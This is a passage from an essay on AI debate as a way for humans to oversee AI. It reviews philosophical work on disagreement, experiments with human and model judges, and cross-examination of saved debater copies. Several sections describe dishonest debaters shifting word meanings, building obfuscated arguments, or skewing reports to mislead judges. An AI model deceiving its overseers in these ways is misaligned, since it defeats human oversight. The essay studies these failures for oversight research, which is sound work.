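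Hasker makes a similar point in his review of van Inwagen's *The Problem of Evil* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2007). The agnostics might begin by thinking theism and atheism equally probable and end by thinking atheism considerably more probable, without believing it. Van Inwagen would presumably call that a win for Theist, but Hasker doubts that many others would.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, suggest that an argument could succeed by making a neutral agnostic more inclined to accept its conclusion, perhaps by some minimum amount. They are also puzzled that van Inwagen rejected the stricter tests because no philosophical argument could pass them, then adopted another test that none passes. Van Inwagen had considered counting an argument as successful if it led agnostics to think God's existence very improbable, but replied that the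 argument from evil could not do even that. An argument that can't change agnostics' views that much might still change them a little.

Hanna's own test makes two changes. The audience should apply the weakest standard on which an argument could give someone knowledge of its conclusion, supposing that the conclusion is true, and the argument has to satisfy only enough of the audience. Van Inwagen assumed that all ideal agnostics would respond alike, but Hanna argues that equally intelligent and unbiased people could have different intuitions about a premise. If 70 per cent of philosophers accept a thesis and all of them know the arguments for it, the fact that the other 30 per cent don't accept it suggests that the arguments could be stronger, but doesn't make the arguments failures.

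A judge who has to say which debater won applies a standard closer to preponderance of the evidence than to proof beyond reasonable doubt. AI debate could therefore produce reasonable verdicts on questions where van Inwagen's agnostics would stay undecided. But judges might still disagree with each other, because people with different intuitions can apply the same modest standard and reach opposite verdicts.

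### Whether disagreement shows that the arguments fail

Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, object to van Inwagen's test and to how he applies it. They argue that even if the test is right, the disagreement among actual philosophers is not a good reason to think that no argument passes it.

Hu reconstructs their objection to van Inwagen's test itself. If a plainly valid argument reached a substantive philosophical conclusion from a few premises everyone knows, it would be as clear a success as philosophy could hope for. But perfectly rational agnostics who knew the premises would already have drawn the conclusion, so the argument would have nobody left to convert and could not pass the test.

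Hu replies that people can know two things without ever considering them together. You may know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants, and that people send flowers to graves, without ever noticing that people send reproductive organs to graves. An argument can convert agnostics by making such a connection. To keep this reply, Hu has to make the agnostics slightly less ideal by supposing that they had limited time to think before the debate. Almeida (2018), in *Being, Freedom, and Method*, instead questions whether any such argument exists. An ideal opponent would try to show that the premises are not obviously true.

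Real judges don't always connect the things they know, so AI debaters might persuade them by finding connections that nobody has noticed. Van Inwagen's inference has little bearing on this possibility, because it concerns arguments that philosophers have already discussed at length. Chalmers's point about deniable premises is a reason to doubt that new arguments would do better, but his evidence also comes from arguments that people were able to think of.

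Kelly and McGrath also give three arguments that they think succeed. According to Almeida, each refutes a substantive thesis by counterexample, and one of those theses is act consequentialism, the view that the right action is always the one with the best outcome. If Kelly and McGrath are right, van Inwagen's claim is too broad. But these arguments, like Gettier's, only rule theories out and don't show which of the remaining theories is true.

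Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, offers a more general reason why disagreement is weak evidence against an argument. He calls an argument "knockdown" if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they had understood it, would be strongly irrational not to accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. Such an argument ought to produce agreement, but it won't if the audience is biased or misreads it. (It can also have a false conclusion. Ballantyne thinks nineteenth-century physicists probably had knockdown arguments for the ether, a medium they believed carried light, which does not exist.)

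Ballantyne gives two reasons why philosophers might still disagree even if someone found a knockdown argument. They may have no real expertise in telling which substantive theses are true, and philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand, partly because philosophers often don't express them clearly. He concludes that we should suspend judgment on whether knockdown arguments would lead to widespread agreement. If he is right, we can't infer from the lack of agreement that no knockdown arguments exist.

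If unclear writing is the main obstacle, AI debaters could help a lot by stating arguments precisely and correcting misreadings, and the objection is wrong that the problem lies in how people weigh arguments. The objection is stronger if philosophers can't tell which theses are true, because human judges could then fail to recognise excellent arguments. Someone who rejects van Inwagen's low opinion of the arguments may therefore have to think less of readers' ability to judge them.

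Ballantyne also argues that someone like van Inwagen, who accepts that other fields have knockdown arguments, should accept that philosophy has some too. For example, historians have established that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, and it follows that the world did not begin five minutes ago. John Keller replies, in an abstract on PhilArchive, that an argument can be knockdown outside philosophy and still beg the question when someone uses it to reach a philosophical conclusion. A sceptic about the past would not grant that Peterson was born in 1925. In an AI debate on the subject, the judge would have to decide whether the debaters may rely on such facts, which is much of what sceptics and their opponents disagree about.

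### Whether the objection defeats itself

Hanna argues that very strict standards for philosophical arguments tend to undermine themselves. Someone who thinks such arguments must leave no reasonable doubt almost certainly cannot show this beyond reasonable doubt. Likewise, van Inwagen's claim that no argument for a substantive thesis succeeds seems to be a substantive thesis itself, so if it is true, no argument for it succeeds, including his own.

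This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove the claim, but it does not make the claim false. Neutral agnostics might stay undecided about every philosophical thesis, including this one. Alexander also infers that anyone who starts out undecided about a controversial thesis and wants to be ideally rational should stay undecided forever.

Philosophers disagree about why they disagree, so the objection to AI debate implies that we shouldn't expect human readers to agree on whether the objection itself is correct. But a substantial chance that debate will fail on moral questions is reason enough for a developer to be cautious about relying on it there. We can also test part of the objection. If clearer arguments and prompt replies made judges agree much more about philosophical questions, we would have good reason to stop blaming the disagreement on how readers weigh arguments.

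### Published philosophy is a poor sort of debate

The objection assumes that philosophers have already tried something like AI debate. They have argued with each other, but slowly and with many gaps. The dispute about van Inwagen's test is typical. He gave the lectures behind his book in 2003 and published the book in 2006. Fischer and Tognazzini responded in 2007, Hanna in 2014, and Kelly and McGrath in 2017. In the volume that contains Kelly and McGrath's essay, van Inwagen replied to seven of the seventeen contributions before stopping for lack of time and space. Readers can't make an author answer the rest. Almeida adds that philosophers often don't argue in good faith and are quick to reject premises that don't suit them.

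AI debaters could go through the same exchange in minutes, and a debater who ignored a serious objection would risk losing. This could help considerably on questions that few philosophers have studied. It would probably help less with free will or the problem of evil, where philosophers have spent decades replying to the main objections and remain divided.

Published philosophy also differs from AI debate in its audience. Surveys of philosophers mostly record the opinions of people who have already taken sides, and van Inwagen himself says that an argument can succeed without converting its opponents. Such surveys are also hard to interpret. Hanna notes that most of the philosophers surveyed favoured atheism, but about 72 per cent of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists may know better arguments, or religious people may be more likely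 to choose the subject. Disagreement among committed philosophers is therefore uncertain evidence about how neutral judges would respond to an AI debate.

### Other explanations for the disagreement

Several of Chalmers's seven explanations do not blame readers, and Daly adds another. He thinks the trouble lies in philosophy's methods and ambitions. Philosophers can attack an argument's premises with the same methods they use to argue for its conclusion, so every argument opens new disputes. A new method would not obviously help, because they would have to argue about whether to trust it. Researchers in other fields avoid many of these disputes by agreeing not to question certain things. Philosophers leave much less unquestioned because they want the most fundamental justification they can get.

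Daly also criticises the view, shared by van Inwagen and McGinn, that the human mind is unsuited to philosophical problems. McGinn compares our difficulty with philosophy to our inability to breathe under water. Daly replies that nobody can breathe under water, whereas some people are clearly better at philosophy than others. Daly adds that even if our minds can't reach the true theory, that doesn't explain why we disagree about theories we fully understand. These criticisms have less force against the objection to debate, which is about how people weigh arguments they do understand.

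If Daly is right, AI debate might help even without better readers. A debate has to end, so the judge, unlike a philosopher, must at some point accept a premise without further argument. But different judges may stop at different premises, and the time limit gives them no reason to choose the same one.

### What the judge has to decide

AI debate could also leave the weighing to a human reader but give that reader a different question, and a change in the burden of proof alone can change the result. Alexander argues that, under van Inwagen's rules, Theist could end the debate in ten seconds by presenting the ontological argument, which tries to prove God's existence from the concept of God. The agnostics need not find the argument convincing, because it casts doubt on Atheist's case as long as it might be sound for all they know. In an AI debate where both sides have to defend an answer,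 merely raising that possibility would do little to help Theist.

The judge in a debate could also decide a much narrower question than whether we have free will. Suppose Bob accuses Alice of changing what she means by "could have done otherwise" partway through the debate. A judge can check this without an opinion about free will. Cross-examination and decomposition are both meant to produce such questions, and aggregation is meant to make the final answer depend less on any one judge.

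Eventually, though, the debate has to return from the narrow questions to the original one. Even if Alice keeps to one meaning throughout, Bob could still say that it describes the wrong kind of freedom. If the judge has to settle that, the outcome again depends on a judgment that philosophers disagree about.

### What would have to be true

The conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true. Differences in how readers weigh arguments could be the main cause of disagreement without being enough to sustain it. If unclear writing and unanswered objections also contribute, removing them might lead readers to agree on some questions. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that differences in how readers weigh arguments would sustain disagreement even after AI debaters had removed every other cause.

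For this argument to work, people would have to disagree about new philosophical arguments as well as familiar ones. However the debaters break up a question for the judge, readers would also have to disagree about at least one part that matters to the answer, as they do about the original question. And judges would have to keep disagreeing after hearing both sides. If a good debate moved people with opposing views towards the same answer, a human judge would not have to be a bottleneck.

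## How judges' prior beliefs respond to hearing both sides

If debate works, a judge who starts out wrong should often finish right. But people who hear both sides of a question should end up about as far apart as they began if human judges are the bottleneck. One possible reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest. Every debate includes a case for the answer the judge already prefers, so a judge could use it to collect reasons for an existing opinion.

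### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios and varied which scenario came first. The order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as the other groups', even though philosophers ought to be among the best human judges of a philosophical argument. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. Depending on the order, 62 or 46 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, according to which using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect.

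Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects on versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a sidetrack where it will kill one. In Push, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone can use a lever to drop the victim into its path instead. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

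The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push did. For Switch and Drop, it was 46 per cent when Switch came first and 70 per cent when Drop did. The order most affected ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. The midpoint of the scale, 4, meant neither good nor bad, so reading another scenario first moved the average verdict on diverting the boxcar from mildly good to mildly bad.

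Philosophers showed order effects about as large as those of the other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases alike when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. The figures for the other philosophers were 42 and 52 per cent. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them, but there is no sign that their expertise reduced the effect. The 40 per cent of philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the problem beforehand were no less affected.

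Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill several hundred people, and chose between saving some of them for certain and taking a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when equivalent options described how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

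Some of this might be reasonable, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than if exactly 200 were saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because experts on framing effects should know that the numbers are meant to be exact. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the order effects. The result about general principles is less secure, because in 2015 the order of the trolley cases made no clear difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59 versus 62 per cent).

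Participants in these studies reacted to cases without hearing anyone argue. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophy graduate students are unusually good at evaluating arguments, so training may improve that skill without making people's reactions to cases any steadier. But those reactions often supply the premises of moral arguments. If Alice wants a judge to conclude that diverting the boxcar is wrong, she should describe the hiker first. Bob can point out what she is doing, but participants told to imagine other versions of the case had a similar warning, and it didn't help them.

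The philosophers also show that a judge can change their mind without responding to a reason. When a judge's view changes during a debate, we still need to know whether the arguments caused the change and whether the new view is closer to the truth.

### Judges with no opinion to correct

The first successful debate experiments avoided the problem of prior belief. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges reached 84 per cent accuracy on questions about science-fiction stories that were hidden from them. The judges had almost nothing to go on beforehand, and in 91 per cent of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

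*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate. The researchers kept 21 of their 30 recruits, choosing them partly by how well they agreed with one another, so the results can't be used to estimate how much ordinary judges would disagree.

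Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on mathematics, science and logic as well as hidden stories, but used language models as judges instead of humans. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen, and it had little or no advantage on the other tasks.

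### Judges who start with an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as a subject on which people had strong opinions. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates in the United States. Half of the judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles and marked true or false.

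In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either. In each consultancy, the judge heard from only one copy. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session. There were 448 sessions of each kind, lasting about 11 minutes on average.

The table splits the results by the judges' general views about COVID-19. The counts in the last two columns follow from the percentages that Rahman and colleagues report.

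| Judges | Format | Accuracy before and after | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 35 of 83 (42%) | 52 of 144 (36%) |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% → 69.0% | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% → 64.3% | 44 of 90 (49%) | 33 of 131 (25%) |

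Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven percentage points from debate, so hearing both sides did not simply confirm what each group already thought. The paper's abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. The gap among sceptics could easily be due to chance.

Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who started out wrong. Across both groups, these judges switched to the right answer in 45 per cent of debates and 46 per cent of consultancies. Debate's advantage came from judges who started out right. They abandoned the right answer in 15 per cent of debates and 31 per cent of consultancies.

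This seems to be because judges often deferred to a lone consultant who disagreed with them. They switched answers 75 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and they were wrong, and 51 per cent of the time when the consultant was wrong and they were right. An opposing debater makes a judge harder to mislead, but also gives a mistaken judge reasons to keep the wrong answer.

Judges kept more than half of their wrong first answers (91 of 165) after the debate. Those who started out wrong with a confidence below 40 on a 100-point scale switched 62 per cent of the time, while those above 70 switched only 33 per cent of the time. In Carro and colleagues' study, single human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and judges with less initial confidence likewise gained more.

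Judges also finished too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone states and what turns out to be true, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so judges' confidence ratings after a debate were only slightly more useful than no opinion.

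These results are better evidence about correcting particular mistakes than about changing someone's outlook. Sceptical judges began almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so a judge's general view of COVID-19 barely predicted which answers would be wrong. For instance, someone who firmly believes in masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and correcting that mistake would leave their view of the pandemic unchanged.

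Similar accuracy doesn't mean that the groups agreed, either. Two groups that are each right about 70 per cent of a set of true-or-false claims could agree on every claim, if they make the same mistakes, or on only 40 per cent, if none of their mistakes overlap.

Irving and colleagues expected that a model predicting human verdicts would judge most debates, and Rahman and colleagues tried something similar. They gave GPT-4o each judge's age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other details, and asked it to judge as that person would. GPT-4o was right more often than the human judges, but it matched the verdict of the person it was imitating in only 66 per cent of debates. A simple description of someone's beliefs is evidently not enough to predict how that person will respond to an argument.

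People sometimes give up firm factual beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which AI conversations tailored to each person's reasons durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories. Those conversations were one-sided, which may be part of why they worked. Rahman and colleagues' lone consultant was also very effective when it happened to be right. But a developer who needs debate doesn't know which side is right, and debaters trained to win may learn to exploit whatever makes one-sided persuasion work.

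### Trusting the AI instead of checking it

A judge may also start with a belief about the AI system, for example that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, and gave another probability. Then they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final one. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

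The model's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. After their research, participants with suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time and those without were right 74 per cent. People who spent up to 16 hours checking the model's answers therefore did no better than if they had accepted them all.

When the model was wrong, research made people more confident in its answer, though less so than when it was right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support for it. Finding nothing would have been good evidence if they had known where to look. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the model's suggested lines of research would have helped a non-expert find its mistakes.

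This experiment did not include a debate. An earlier trial by the same team came closer to one, with 192 people who could talk to a weaker model before answering. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people who used it and 73 per cent for people who also read one argument for each answer. Reading both sides did not reliably make people more accurate than the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several rounds, in which each side can answer the other, and they say their results may not apply to such debates.

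Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered questions better than either did alone. That result seemed to show that people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. But on the general-knowledge questions, people who talked to the model longer were less likely to be right, and those who didn't talk to it at all did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants probably gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

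A person and a model can score higher together than either does alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 per cent of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70 per cent. A model also scores 70 per cent, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 82 per cent without catching any of the model's mistakes on the questions they don't know. As questions get harder, the person knows fewer answers and the advantage disappears.

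Judges in hidden-story experiments can't already know what happens in the story, because they haven't read it. Rahman and colleagues account for judges' prior beliefs by recording each judge's answer before the debate. Their comparison of debate with consultancy is more open to criticism. The consultant argued for a false answer about half the time, whereas a real AI system may usually be right, and debate's whole advantage came from protecting judges against false advice. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges using a scalable oversight method did better than judges who heard from a leading model that chose its own answer.

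Deference could also produce agreement about philosophy. If people believed an AI system was wiser than they were and knew it favoured compatibilism, many might become compatibilists without getting any better at weighing the arguments. Debate can avoid this by having copies of one system argue both sides, so that judges don't learn which answer it favours.

### What known answers can and cannot show

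All these debate experiments used questions with known answers. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, by one of the researchers behind the hidden-story experiment, explains why. Because nobody can check whether debate helps people outperform human experts, researchers test whether it helps non-experts match them, an approach called sandwiching. If it does, they have some reason to hope that debate would also help experts do better.

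A judge may reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most oversight research scores whether judges accept or reject a solution, and rarely checks whether those who reject a flawed one have found the flaw. A judge could do well by noticing signs that happen to accompany mistakes, such as vagueness, and then fail on harder questions where those signs are missing. To help researchers test this, Recchia and colleagues assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics and other subjects whose flaws experts had identified.

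The experiments show that people can often use opposing arguments to find an answer that a text or body of evidence already settles. This is good evidence against the idea that people hear only what they want to hear, but much weaker evidence about how they would judge questions such as free will. *Empirical Progress on Debate* also rejects the idea that a truthful system could just tell us what we ought to do, because we have no reliable way to supervise its answers to such questions. People value different things, so even which arguments are relevant may depend on who is judging.

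Without known answers, researchers can still measure whether people who start far apart move closer together. Probability theory gives a standard for how they should respond to the same evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose one judge gives a claim a 10 per cent chance and another gives it 90 per cent, and both think a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The first judge should move to 25 per cent and the second to about 96. After five independent, equally strong pieces of evidence, the first judge also reaches about 96 per cent, and the second is almost certain. Different starting points don't prevent agreement if there is enough evidence and the judges agree on how strong it is.

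If judges disagree about how much a piece of evidence counts, further evidence may not bring their beliefs closer together. One judge might think that an argument strongly supports a claim, while another gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes their view. The objection to AI debate is that philosophical disagreement is mostly of this kind.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

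The closest test on a question without a known answer concerned whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who were not worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group were all specialists in the subject. The sceptical group consisted of two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

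The sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the outcome.

| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
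|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's forecast started at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. The discussion may have contributed little even to this small convergence, because many participants said that something other than its arguments had changed their minds.

The two groups agreed about a good deal. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent for sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned. They gave fairly similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent, that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced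 AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The organisers asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds and would mostly be known by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The questions that mattered most to one group often mattered little to the other, so investigating them might satisfy one side without changing the other's mind.

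Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. In terms of the formula above, the groups assigned different likelihood ratios to the same arguments. Another argument of that kind would not have settled this, because the sceptics would have given it little weight too.

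An earlier and larger study had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much.

This is some of the best evidence for the objection to AI debate, because these participants had time, understood each other and had been asked to find the source of their disagreement. But the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and they were arguing for their own views, so they resemble the committed philosophers in a survey more than judges who come to a question fresh. The organisers also asked about the future, so events may eventually show who was closer, which philosophers who disagree about free will can't expect.

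Experiments don't always lead opponents to agree either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Several thought they had learned when each theory holds, which is progress even if nobody changed their mind.

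### People without settled views

People who are new to a subject change their views more easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, gave a short talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then put common objections to him for about 35 minutes. Before and after the event, 89 audience members said how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

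The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. This fits Chalmers's impression that his arguments persuaded people most when they didn't already have firm views.

The audience did not move closer to agreement, however. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject and people who knew little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers gave higher estimates than the more knowledgeable group. The newcomers also gained the most confidence. It is not yet clear whether they had learned something or had just heard a persuasive speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the contest was uneven because the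 objections came from a moderator.

Developers who want judges to respond to arguments could therefore choose people without settled views. But there is little evidence on whether such judges would all respond in the same way to a balanced debate on a philosophical subject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied AI debates on subjective questions and found that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal, but the judge was a language model. The paper suggests that future work test human judges and measure their prior beliefs.

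A direct test would show AI debates about free will to people who have never studied it, and record how probable each of them thinks compatibilism is before and after. Half would hear the compatibilist first, and the other half would hear the opponent first. If the judges' estimates drew closer together whichever side spoke first, that would count against the objection. If the two halves moved in different directions, speaking order would be influencing the judges, as the order of cases influenced the philosophers' judgments about the boxcar.

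## What cross-examination adds

A judge can follow an argument only if its words keep the same meaning from one step to the next. Debaters can change a word's meaning without saying anything plainly false. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* (2020) how this spoiled the debates they ran at OpenAI. Their remedy is cross-examination, in which one debater questions a saved copy of the other about what it meant.

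### An iceberg with two meanings

In these experiments, people stood in for AI debaters. They argued over short physics puzzles that confused the judges. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. At first the debaters wrote freely, and dishonest ones ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. When the researchers required each debate to narrow to a single disputed claim, dishonest debaters changed what they meant by the claim.

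One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the total volume of displaced water stays the same and nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would cause a spill, but there is no increase. The debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases and the second to defend the claim that the increase causes a spill.

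When a phrase has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the other side intends. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" has many reasonable readings. Debaters also had only 250 characters for an argument, so honest ones had to be vague too, and the judge couldn't simply punish vagueness. A debater asked to clarify mid-debate may also know which step is under attack, and can choose the meaning that protects it.

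### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. A debater makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The debate continues. If the opponent later needs to know what the claim meant, it writes a question of up to 200 characters.
3. The copy, which has read the debate only as far as the claim, answers in up to 200 characters.
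4. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times, each time of a fresh copy. The copies can't communicate.
5. The opponent chooses which answers to quote to the judge, who holds the debater to them.

The judge reads only the quoted answers, so the questioning takes up little of the judge's time.

This is easy to arrange with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that developers can run the same model again with the other messages removed from its input. The copy has the same knowledge as the original and the same training to win, but it lacks the information to tailor its answer. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020) that it doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine.

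Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It counts three that are no greater than 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The opponent asks a copy of the debater whether "between" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime left. If it says yes, both counts are right, but both include 5, so they don't add up to five different primes. If some copies say yes and others say no, the opponent can quote the contradiction.

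Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in several practical examples, but this was an impression from their own trials, not a measured gain in judges' accuracy. They also expected debaters to look for ways round it. For example, a copy might reply that a question is badly framed, but the opponent can quote that reply if the debater later relies on the point. Training could also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with one another but its opponent can't predict their answers, which is hard when the opponent is a copy of the same model.

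Consistent answers can still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a form of cross-examination in which a debater reports probabilities and its opponent can challenge any report that is clearly wrong. Because small errors have to be allowed, a debater can skew many reports slightly in the same direction and still win. Over many rounds, this can convey a good deal to the judge about a matter the debate was not supposed to address. Checking for a persistent slant across several rounds reduces the problem but makes more work for the judge.

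### What the theory gains

Cross-examination lets a judge settle questions whose full answer is too long for anyone to write down. For example, a judge might have to decide whether a university can fit 2¹⁰⁰ exams into three time slots without a clash, given a short formula that determines which pairs of exams share a student. A complete timetable would prove that the exams fit, but nobody could read it.

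Suppose Bob falsely claims that such a timetable exists. If Alice questions him directly about a few exams, he can fit each answer to his earlier ones. If she puts each question to a separate copy of Bob, the copies can't adjust their answers to one another. Either they all answer from the same timetable, which must contain a clash somewhere, or they sometimes contradict each other about the same exam. Alice is as capable as Bob and can predict what his copies will say, so she knows which exams to ask about. The judge only has to check that two exams share a student and that Bob's copies put them in the same slot.

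This question belongs to the class NEXP. When the answer to a NEXP question is yes, there is a proof that a computer could check step by step, but it may be exponentially long, meaning that adding one symbol to the question can double the proof's length. Without cross-examination, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory. Cross-examination lets the same judge settle questions in NEXP, provided that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

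Real debaters have limited computing power. If Alice can't work out where Bob's timetable goes wrong, she doesn't know which exams to ask about. A debater can exploit this weakness with an obfuscated argument, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly find. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought their earlier hopes had been too optimistic, and that a judge could trust only conclusions that such limited debaters were able to verify. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still considered it unclear whether debate would work with such debaters.

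Even then, cross-examination can save the judge a lot of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves this for computations that the debaters can carry out in polynomial time. One debater writes out every step, the other points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is.

### What philosophers have instead

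Philosophers have questioned each other in this spirit since Socrates. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what piety is and shows that Euthyphro's answers conflict with his other beliefs, until Euthyphro says he has to leave. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles tires of the questions and Socrates has to answer some of them himself. This kind of questioning can expose a contradiction within minutes, but it needs a willing partner, who hears the questions in order and may see where they are leading.

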